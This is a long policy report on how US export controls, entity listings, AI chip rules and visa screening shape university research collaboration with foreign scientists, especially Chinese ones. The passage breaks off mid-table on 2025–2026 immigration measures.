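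The student would need a licence if the company had instead supplied a recipe for manufacturing gate-all-around transistors, which the newest chips use. In September 2024 BIS introduced what it called a limited number of deemed export requirements, covering this process and some quantum technology. For most of this technology, the requirements apply to people from China, Russia and other countries in BIS's more restricted groups. The student would not need a licence under these requirements to see the layout of a chip made with the recipe, because the entry covers manufacturing, not circuit design. BIS let most foreign staff already in their jobs carry on.

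Older controls apply to other kinds of chip technology. BIS's standard licence conditions prohibit access to radiation-hardened circuits, which can survive in space or near a nuclear explosion, and to the design of advanced lithography machines. Their general limit is 65-nanometre chips, which were new around 2006, so the conditions are a poor guide to what BIS would approve today.

The university might avoid the problem by keeping the student away from the files. It would write a technology control plan, which sets out who may enter a room or open a folder. This works if the restricted part of the project is separate from the rest, which is less common than such plans suggest.

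### How conference papers led to the exclusion

The American government sometimes interfered with open research in the early 1980s. In February 1980, shortly before a meeting in Santa Barbara on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing data, the Commerce Department warned the organisers that admitting scientists from the Soviet bloc could break export law. The organisers withdrew their invitations, and foreigners who attended had to promise not to pass on what they learned. A year later the heads of five research universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested to the government that it was extending rules on equipment sales to teaching and research. In August 1982, after the Defense Department objected, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

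The National Academy of Sciences had by then set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study the dispute. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open science and universities. The panel recommended leaving most university research free of controls and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It preferred security through accomplishment (staying ahead by doing better research) to security through secrecy.

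The Corson panel described a narrow grey area of research that was too sensitive to leave open but did not justify classification. To fall into it, a technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from science to application. It also had to have direct military uses, offer the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and be unavailable from other countries with weaker controls. For such work, the panel would have accepted contracts that limited foreigners' participation and gave the government time to comment on papers.

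President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), of September 1985, declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded research at universities, the government was to classify it. The directive left no grey area between open research and secret research, which universities could decline.

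NSDD-189 leaves room for export controls, because it allows restrictions that US statutes provide for, and export controls rest on statutes. It also binds government agencies as presidential policy, so a later president could replace it without asking Congress, though none has. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the National Academies. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* says the Defense Department issued a memorandum in May 2010 to keep its officials from restricting fundamental research.

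### A prison sentence, a lawsuit and the penalties

The case of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, shows how the exclusion can fail. Through a small company in Knoxville, he worked on an Air Force project to control drones in flight using plasma. The work fell under ITAR, and the contract restricted foreigners' access. Roth had two foreign graduate students, one from China and one from Iran. The Chinese student was originally supposed to do unrestricted work while an American colleague handled the military data, but this separation broke down as the researchers shared reports. Roth also took project material to China in 2006, after the university's export control officer had warned him about it.

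A jury convicted Roth in September 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the technology was on the military list. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2011, holding that he only had to know his conduct was illegal. The case is a warning to professors who ignore their compliance office. It is weaker evidence of danger to people who make an honest mistake, because Roth's compliance office had warned him.

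As a doctoral student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department, which treated encryption as a weapon at the time, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

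The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licence requirement was lawful. Researchers can now publish most encryption code freely. It is still uncertain how far the Constitution would protect a scientist who published other controlled technology.

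The maximum penalties are severe. A wilful violation of the EAR or ITAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty for an EAR violation without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum was the greater of $374,474 per violation and twice the value of the transaction. The corresponding fixed amount for ITAR was about $1.27 million. BIS and the State Department, which administers ITAR, can also bar offenders from exporting.

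Universities have paid far less. Princeton agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000 after it disclosed that it had shipped animal pathogens abroad without licences. In 2024 BIS imposed a suspended export ban, but no fine, on Indiana University for exporting fruit flies that carried part of the gene for ricin, a poison. Both cases involved shipments, which leave records that unlicensed explanations usually don't, so the small number of cases against universities is not good evidence that they follow the deemed export rule.

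### Pressure to narrow the exclusion

Critics argue that the exclusion leaves most of the important information uncontrolled. A report on Chinese students and scholars abroad, described in the South China Morning Post, found that export controls and intellectual property law did not cover most of the technical data that China acquired through programmes supporting its researchers in the United States. Much of it was fundamental research or general expertise, such as how to design a laboratory. The report warned that openness also benefits the People's Liberation Army, because the Chinese state directs civilian scientists to help the military.

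This concern led to several proposals. In December 2023 a House committee on China recommended export licences for research using some controlled items, as Taylor (2023) reported for the American Institute of Physics. A report by Representative Michael McCaul urged reform of NSDD-189, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, proposed a tighter definition of fundamental research. The National Law Review later listed this among the changes exporters should watch.

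Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes two proposals in Congress. A September 2025 bill would leave the exclusion intact but deny federal money for fundamental research with a broad group of foreign institutions, including Chinese universities that support defence work. A draft amendment to the 2026 defence bill would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with foreign entities of concern. Congress did not enact the amendment.

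The White House has been less specific. Its August 2026 strategy called for "novel security solutions" to protect American research and promised to attract leading foreign scientists, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). In June, BIS had sent the White House a draft rule on "critical technologies controls", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). Such rules add technologies to the control list. They don't restrict open results, but they increase the number of inputs that a foreign student is not allowed to see.

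The exclusion appears to be intact as of early December 2026. BIS's text dates from June 2016, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes nothing about fundamental research or deemed exports. BIS could still change the exclusion quickly, because Congress has exempted it from the usual duty to consult the public before changing export rules.

A narrower exclusion would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. If researchers could still publish freely, a foreign rival would get the results a little later, in a journal. The change could hold back the unwritten know-how that people pick up by working together, and that is a real advantage. But to protect that know-how, the government would have to keep foreign students out of the daily work of the laboratory, much of which they do. The Corson panel's grey area, limited to a few fast-moving technologies,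 seems more defensible than a general change in the definition, though officials would have to keep the list short.

### How other countries treat the same conversation

Suppose the Chinese student had taken her place in another country, and a supervisor there wanted to explain a controlled manufacturing recipe to her.

In Britain, the supervisor would usually need no export licence. British controls apply when technology leaves the country, including by e-mail or on a laptop. They apply to conversations within the country mainly when the speaker knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction. Britain instead vets many foreign students in sensitive subjects before they arrive. Its research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only basic scientific research, not work aimed mainly at a practical goal. An engineer in Manchester may therefore need a licence to e-mail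 unpublished results to Shanghai when an engineer in Michigan would not.

Japan's rules depend on who has influence over the listener. Until May 2022, a supervisor could generally share controlled technology freely with foreigners who had taken a job in Japan or lived there for six months. Since then, the supervisor has needed permission if the listener works under contract for a foreign government or company, receives a quarter or more of his or her income from a foreign government, or acts on a foreign government's instructions. These categories may cover a Chinese student on a large Chinese government scholarship or a Japanese professor with a second job in Beijing, but may not cover a Chinese student who pays her own way. This test fits the stated worry better than nationality does, but universities have to ask people about their income and obligations, and mostly have to rely on their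 answers.

Australia moved closer to the American model with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which made it an offence to supply controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Penalties of up to ten years in prison have applied since March 2025. The Act exempts citizens and permanent residents of 25 listed countries, not including China. It also exempts fundamental research, both basic and applied, if the results are intended for open publication and their disclosure is not subject to security restrictions.

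Australia tightened these rules partly so that the United States would loosen its own. Under AUKUS, the security partnership between the two countries and Britain, the United States wanted its partners to have comparable controls before it would drop licence requirements for them. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange most military technology under ITAR without individual licences, apart from a list of excluded items. BIS had already removed most of its own licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024. A laboratory in Melbourne can now share more technology with an American partner, but it may need a permit to share the same technology with its own Chinese student.

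## How do controls on chips and listed institutions reach research?

A partner's employer can matter as much as the partner's nationality. Suppose the Shanghai group that runs simulations for the American cancer laboratory belongs to a university that BIS adds to the Entity List. The group members' nationalities and research are unchanged, but the American laboratory could now break the law by sending them a box of plastic pipette tips.

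### What a listing forbids

BIS started the Entity List in 1997. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the officials need reasonable grounds to believe that its activities threaten American security or foreign policy, or might come to. They don't have to show that it has broken a law.

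Each entry has its own terms. The strictest require a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" and set a presumption of denial, so BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The control list covers fairly specialised goods, but almost any object in the United States, including pipette tips, is subject to the EAR.

Export controls also cover software, unless it is already public. In June 2020, soon after BIS listed the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese engineering university with close military ties, its students found that they could no longer use MATLAB, a program that engineers all over the world use for routine calculations. Unlisted Chinese universities could still buy it from MathWorks, its American maker.

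A listing still allows much collaboration. Published information and the results of fundamental research are outside the EAR, so the American laboratory may read the Shanghai group's papers, discuss open results with its members and write an article with them. It may also receive data from Shanghai, because a listing restricts only what is sent to an organisation. But the research exclusion covers only information, so the laboratory would need a licence to send the group a vial of its own cells.

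BIS also keeps an Unverified List of organisations whose honesty as customers it could not check. American officials usually check by visiting to see whether an item is where the buyer said it would be. Exporters can still supply an organisation on this list, but they cannot use licence exceptions, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer before sending even goods that need no licence. In China these visits depend on the government's cooperation, so a university can be listed because officials in Beijing did not arrange one. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to move organisations from the Unverified List to the Entity List if their government keeps blocking a check for another 60 days.

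In April 2019 BIS put several Chinese universities on the Unverified List, including Renmin and Tongji, which have many partners abroad. In ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019), Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, predicted that American universities would become more cautious about their Chinese counterparts, a subtler effect than a sudden halt to cooperation.

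Caution is a reasonable response to the penalties. BIS can fine a university for breaking the rules by accident, but the university's compliance office loses nothing by turning down a collaboration. An ordinary project can also combine work that is allowed with work that needs a licence. The two groups can write a paper together, but a student in the American laboratory may need a licence to e-mail Shanghai a program that the group never meant to release. A university that does not trust its staff to notice the difference may find it simpler to forbid the whole project.

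### The Affiliates Rule

BIS lists organisations by name, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to stop this. It extended the restrictions to any company that was at least half owned by listed organisations together, directly or through other companies.

Most Chinese universities are public bodies with no shareholders, so the rule mattered less for them than for the companies they own, such as start-ups that make instruments. An American laboratory that wanted to work with such a company would have to find out who owned it.

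AAU, an association of leading American research universities, and two other groups accepted in a joint letter to BIS that complex ownership could help companies evade controls. But they objected that BIS had left universities to investigate ownership themselves. Checking a government database of restricted parties would no longer be enough, because it did not include unlisted affiliates. BIS had not defined an adequate check or promised to publish its own findings, so a hundred universities might each investigate the same Chinese partner and reach different conclusions.

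The harder problem was missing information. If a university knew that a listed organisation owned part of a partner but not how much, it had to find out or apply for a licence. Some partners would be unable or unwilling to say. The associations predicted that universities would drop useful projects because they couldn't verify the ownership, and that precautionary applications would slow licensing for everyone else. They asked for a promise not to punish universities that had made documented checks in good faith, and for relief for projects already under way.

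These predictions come from organisations with an interest in lighter rules, and nobody has been able to test them properly because the rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi agreed a trade truce under which China suspended new controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, to 10 January 2027. BIS issued the extension without public consultation and put off addressing the comments on the original rule. A university planning a project for next spring has to guess whether the rule will be in force, and that may depend more on rare earths than on what universities have told BIS.

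### Rules that follow a product abroad

American export controls still apply after goods leave the United States. If the hospital in Heidelberg buys an American instrument and later lends it to the listed university in Shanghai, the loan is a re-export and needs an American licence, even though no American takes part. Passing the instrument to another organisation in Germany could also fall under the controls, as a transfer within the country.

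A German instrument with American parts may also be subject to the EAR. For shipments to China, the rules usually apply if controlled American components make up more than 25% of the instrument's value. BIS generally does not regulate products below this threshold, known as the de minimis level.

The foreign direct product rules go further, because they can apply to a product with no American parts if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Nvidia's H100 chip, widely used in AI research, is made in a Taiwanese factory that relies on American tools, so the United States can regulate its sale by a company in Singapore to a buyer in Thailand.

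The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips and supercomputers in 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions for chipmaking equipment and for certain listed companies. Few scientists will have to work through these rules, but a laboratory in Shanghai that is refused a chip by an American supplier can't get around the refusal by ordering the same chip from a dealer in Dubai, because the dealer needs the licence too.

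### Four years of chip controls

The controls on AI chips apply to China as a whole, so they affect even universities that are not on any list. On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful chips there, with a presumption that applications would be denied. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and many kinds of items for use in Chinese supercomputers, some of which university scientists use.

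To be controlled, a chip originally had to meet two tests: a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, met both. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which calculated just as fast but had a slower connection. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, it dropped the connection test. The revision also affected the RTX 4090, a gaming card that many academic groups use because they can't afford anything better, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

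The next big change came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. It allowed for research by exempting small orders. In most countries outside the arms-embargoed group that includes China, each buyer could order up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year under this exemption, and few universities want more than that.

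The same rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, on the reasoning that a rival who obtained them would have the finished model without needing the chips to train it. The control covered only models that had taken more than 10^26 calculations to train, which was far beyond any university's means. It exempted published weights, in line with the treatment of published research.

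The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which made it unclear whether a Chinese company's branch outside China needed a licence for advanced chips. About a year later the Commerce Department said in guidance that it did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them.

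US policy on sales to China itself had meanwhile loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under the rule's conditions (Federal Register, 2026), a maker may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships of the same product to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. In principle, an unlisted Chinese university could now get an H200 lawfully if its supplier obtained a licence.

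Listed universities were not supposed to benefit, because the sale must also comply with the controls on end users. Yet a listed university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records described by Baptista (2026) in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes CNN's finding that at least six listed universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. A listing restricts the seller, but once chips are in China they can be transferred to other owners, and American inspectors need permission to visit.

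### What changed in November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese group that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. In 2024 Reuters found procurement documents showing that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips. This was legal because BIS did not treat remote computing as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, limits large rentals of this kind. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing to customers headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips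 also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. There is no de minimis level, so building the chips into a foreign server does not remove the need for a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which it does not regard as the same threat.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, on which it performs half as many operations. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it takes only 334 chips. Data centres will probably need fewer chips to reach the threshold each year, because BIS fixed it in units of computing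 power and chips keep getting faster.

If the Shanghai group rented 64 H100s in Malaysia to simulate tumours, it would use about 1,013,000 TPP, or 8% of the limit. That seems low enough, unless the data centre has to count all its Chinese customers' use together. Morrison Foerster call the method of counting a key issue for public comments, and advise operators to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. If use is combined across customers, a small academic group could lose its access because a large AI company rents space in the same data centre.

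It is also unclear whether BIS meant the rule to cover universities as customers. Its summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in China, but its longer explanation refers to "an entity headquartered in" such a country. "Entity" is the broader term, and BIS also uses it for the Entity List, which includes universities. The rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. Still, a data centre's lawyers would take a risk by assuming that a Chinese university was exempt, and a university order for 758 chips would be unusual enough to make them ask.

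Another part of the rule may affect more researchers. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, but the National University of Singapore has neither. BIS also removed several licence exceptions with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, apparently including the one for small orders. So a professor in Singapore or São Paulo who wants a single H100 server for work unrelated to China may have to wait for a licence.

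The November rule also took private model weights off the control list, but an American developer probably still could not give them to a university whose listing covers everything subject to the EAR.

### Megaspeed

The remote access rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials suspected of helping to get Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had for years been one of Nvidia's bigger customers. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company and federal agents inspected its premises, after which the Justice Department took over with a criminal inquiry, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Singapore has had its own investigation since February 2025, into possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump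 Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

Little of this drew public attention until November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed an affair, reportedly with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang (no relation). AFP reported that American authorities suspected her of spying for China. Singapore's government has stressed that its inquiry is not about espionage, and Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with the American authorities.

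The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the Commerce Department for being slow to act. When BIS announced the remote access rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, points out that listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run, so a listing can gradually degrade a data centre that is full of chips.

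BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diverting chips. Such a risk is enough for a listing under the committee's test. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place, so the listing does not prove that chips reached China.

The scandal seems to have sped up the rule more than caused it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule had been long awaited, and it amends ten parts of BIS's regulations, which officials are unlikely to have rewritten in a week.

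### Who may review a paper

Journals and conferences are wary of involving listed organisations in peer review because it requires sharing unpublished work with outsiders. In May 2019, shortly after BIS listed Huawei, the large New York-based engineering association IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers or handle submissions. IEEE feared that sending a manuscript to a Huawei engineer might count as an export to Huawei. Huawei employees could still join IEEE, attend conferences and publish.

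Chinese scientists were furious about the restriction. A Peking University professor resigned from the editorial boards of two IEEE journals, and the China Computer Federation suspended some of its ties with the association. IEEE dropped the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Much of the answer was already in the EAR, which treat a manuscript as published information when someone sends it to an editor or reviewer intending it to become public if accepted.

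Treasury sanctions can forbid services as well as exports. In 2003 the Treasury's sanctions office ruled that IEEE needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. It told IEEE in April 2004 that its peer review and editing were allowed, and issued a general permission for publishers that December, after several had sued. Sanctions on a particular institution can still be stricter than a BIS listing. Since August 2022, Americans have needed Treasury permission for most dealings with Skoltech, a research university in Moscow that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to set up.

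NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, confused sanctions with export controls in March 2026. Its instructions for authors barred institutions under American sanctions from services such as peer review, but linked to a government search tool that also covers organisations on the Entity List. Read literally, the instructions excluded papers from Huawei and many Chinese universities. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. Within days the organisers corrected the instructions, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and limited the restriction to the Treasury's list of people and organisations Americans may not deal with.

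## How do visa rules decide which researchers may come?

When an American cancer laboratory hires a postdoc from China to work on site, she needs the US government's permission to come, and further permissions if she wants to stay. Officials may judge her by her plans, her nationality, her field or where she has studied, and courts rarely review their decisions.

### From the first visa to a green card

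Most foreign scientists who make careers in the United States start as students on an F-1 visa. After a degree, they can work for one to three years under optional practical training (OPT), an extension of the student visa. Many then move to the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, and later to a green card. A postdoc hired from abroad on a J-1 visa skips the student stage. O'Brien (2026) points out in *Closing America's Front Door* that a foreign scientist needs government approval at every step, unlike an American-born scientist, who can go from a doctorate to a job without it.

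| Step | What it allows | Where the government can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 or J-1 visa | Travel to the border to ask for entry | A consular officer doubts the applicant's plans or sees a security risk |
| Arrival | Study or research | A customs officer at the airport turns the traveller away |
| OPT | One year of work, or three in science and engineering | US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), denies the work permit |
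| H-1B | Usually up to six years of work | USCIS rejects the employer's petition, or a company's candidate loses the lottery |
| Green card | Permanent residence | USCIS rejects the application, or an annual limit delays it for years |

At the first step, a consular officer can refuse a student or exchange visa to anyone who has not shown that they plan to leave when their stay ends. Yet according to figures O'Brien cites, three quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. The law allows this, because people may change their minds and apply for another status. But a young scientist who honestly says at the start that they hope to stay can be refused the visa.

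Officers often refuse student visas. Excel Africa's *Student Visa Refusals Reached High of 35% Last Year* cites the 35% rate from Shorelight, a company that recruits international students, and reports that the rate was above 90% for some countries. Most of these refusals happen because officers doubt that the applicant will go home, not because of concerns about sensitive technology.

Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, unless the State Department grants a waiver. The rule applies if a government paid for the exchange or if the visitor's home country has asked for people with their skills to return. In December 2024 the department took China and India off the list of countries covered by the skills condition, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to the cancer laboratory's postdoc.

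Congress limits new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, and companies enter a lottery for them, but universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt. Green cards have their own annual limits, including one on the share that can go to people born in any single country, so scientists from India and China wait longest.

The steps can overlap. A 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire describes how Rasul Choupanzadeh, an electrical engineer, petitioned for an employment-based green card in April 2024, while he was still a doctoral student at the University of Idaho. USCIS approved the petition that November, a month before he graduated, and then gave him a year of OPT from January 2025. An approved petition only establishes that a person qualifies, so he still needed a separate decision to become a permanent resident.

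A visa is also different from permission to stay, so scientists can live lawfully in the United States for years after the visa in their passport expires, as long as they keep to the terms of their status. If they leave, most need a new visa to return, which means a new interview and perhaps a new security check. This is why Andrea Liu's postdoc would not risk a trip to France.

### How officers look for technology transfer

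Immigration law requires consular officers to refuse a visa to anyone they have reasonable ground to believe is coming to break or evade the laws on exporting goods, technology or sensitive information, even if that is only an incidental purpose of the trip. This applies even if the officer has no proof and the applicant has not yet broken any of those laws.

Few consular officers could tell from a two-minute interview whether a project on ceramic coatings has military uses. To help them, the State Department drew up the Technology Alert List, which named sensitive fields. The August 2002 version included nuclear technology, missiles, advanced computing, robotics, urban planning and much of biotechnology. The department later stopped publishing the list, so applicants can't be sure whether their field is on it.

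When an applicant's work appeared to match the list, the consulate could ask Washington for a check code-named Visas Mantis, which dates from 1998. The FBI and other agencies then looked for reasons to object. At first, a consulate could issue the visa if it heard nothing within a set time. After the attacks of September 2001, it had to wait for an answer. Consulates also began referring more applicants, and Mantis cases rose from about 1,000 in 2000 to about 14,000 in 2002.

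The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took a random sample of cases involving science students and scholars from April to June 2003 and found that the check took 67 days on average. Much of the delay was clerical. The agencies' computer systems could not easily exchange information, and consular officers said they had too little guidance on whom to refer. By November 2004, after the State Department had set up a dedicated team and written clearer instructions, the average had fallen to about 15 days, with the check still in place. In 2005 the department also extended students' clearances to up to four years, so that those who travelled home would not need a new check every year.

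Applicants now usually encounter these checks as administrative processing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), State Department guidance does not let officers put an application on hold, so they must formally refuse it and then continue the review. The applicant sees "refused" on the department's website, although the department may still issue the visa. The length of the review varies by case, which makes it hard for a laboratory to plan around a start date.

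Visa officers now also review what applicants post online. The State Department first applied this check to students and exchange visitors, then extended it to H-1B workers and their families on 15 December 2025, according to Employment Law Worldview. H-1B applicants must make their social media profiles public.

### The proclamation on Chinese graduate students

Under Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, officials judge applicants individually, mainly on their CVs. The proclamation bars Chinese citizens from entering on an F or J visa for graduate study or research if they have ties to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy. This strategy uses civilian research and technology to strengthen the armed forces. The ties that count are funding, employment, study and research, and past study and jobs count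 as well as present ones. Undergraduates are exempt (Fragomen, 2020), as are people working in fields that officials decide do not help the strategy.

The government has never published a list of the organisations or the exempt fields, so applicants and universities have had to work them out from refusals. The clearest cases are military-linked universities such as the Harbin Institute of Technology.

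The proclamation could cover a postdoc who took her first degree at Harbin ten years ago, even if she then earned a doctorate in Munich and has only ever worked on tumours, unless officials place her work in an exempt field. It would not cover someone who studied elsewhere and now designs missile guidance, though another security screen should catch him. The main argument for judging researchers by where they studied is that an officer can easily check a degree, but a degree is weak evidence of what somebody intends to do.

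The number of people the proclamation has stopped is uncertain. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). The department's statistics for the year to September 2021 show nearly 2,000 refusals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the policy could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 people a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who would otherwise start American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The estimate depends on guesses about which universities officials had in mind. The official counts leave out students who expected a refusal and never applied.

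Proclamation 10043 has no end date, and it is still in force after President Biden left it in place. Its reach may be growing. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and DJI. *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, on the immigration law site Law and Border, warns that applicants may now be denied visas over ties to a listed company, even though some of the companies have few or no military contracts. For AI researchers this could matter more than the original policy, because internships at Baidu or Alibaba are common among Chinese computer scientists.

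The proclamation covers only F and J visas. A university could therefore apply for an H-1B for the same postdoc without entering the lottery. She would still have to pass the technology-transfer screen, and until this year the university might also have had to pay a $100,000 fee.

### Why a court will not usually review a refusal

An applicant who thinks the consular officer made a mistake can apply again but generally can't sue, because foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter the United States and Congress gave visa decisions to the executive. Judges call this rule consular nonreviewability.

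*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) arose when the US government refused to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist who had accepted an invitation to speak at Stanford in 1969. The law at the time excluded people who advocated communism, but the attorney general could waive the ban, and Mandel had received waivers for visits in 1962 and 1968. The government said it refused a waiver this time because he had gone beyond the stated purpose of his 1968 trip, although nobody seems to have told him of any conditions. American professors sued alongside him, claiming that the First Amendment protected their right to hear and debate him in person.

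The Supreme Court accepted that the professors had a constitutional interest and that a telephone link was not a full substitute for a visit, but it ruled against them six to three. It held that if the executive gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for an exclusion, judges will not examine that reason further or weigh it against the interests of the Americans who want to meet the visitor. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that judges could not know whether a reason was genuine if they refused to examine it.

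*Mandel* allows Americans to bring a limited challenge to a visa refusal that affects their own rights. In 2004 the government revoked the visa of Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss scholar who had accepted a post at the University of Notre Dame. Officials later refused him another because he had donated to a charity that they linked to Hamas. American academic groups sued, and in 2009 an appeals court sent the case back because nothing showed that the consular officer had given Ramadan a chance to prove he did not know about the link. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton lifted his exclusion in January 2010, more than five years after he should have started work. In 2024 the Supreme Court reaffirmed the general rule in *Department of State v. Muñoz*, holding that a citizen had no constitutional right to have her foreign husband admitted.

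A visa delay is easier to challenge in court than a refusal. The Congressional Research Service reports that most courts that have considered the question have treated an application in administrative processing as unfinished, even though the officer has formally refused it. A judge can then order the government to decide, but the government may still refuse the visa.

Courts have much more power over general rules than over individual visa decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside a rule if the agency had no authority to make it, skipped the required public consultation or failed to give good reasons. The judge does not have to second-guess an officer's opinion of any one applicant. Universities, unions and states can bring these cases from inside the country and show that the rule costs them money.

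In 2025, the government revoked or terminated thousands of student visas, and in many cases also closed the electronic records that show a student's lawful status. After scores of lawsuits, DHS restored the records, so the students could continue studying. Most of the suits did not challenge the visa revocations themselves, because lawyers thought courts could not review them, and a student who left the country would need a new visa to return. In March 2026, however, a judge allowed a university association to proceed with a challenge to the mass revocation as a policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

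### The new rules of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has changed, or tried to change, nearly every step on the path from student to permanent resident. In early December 2026 its main measures stand as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
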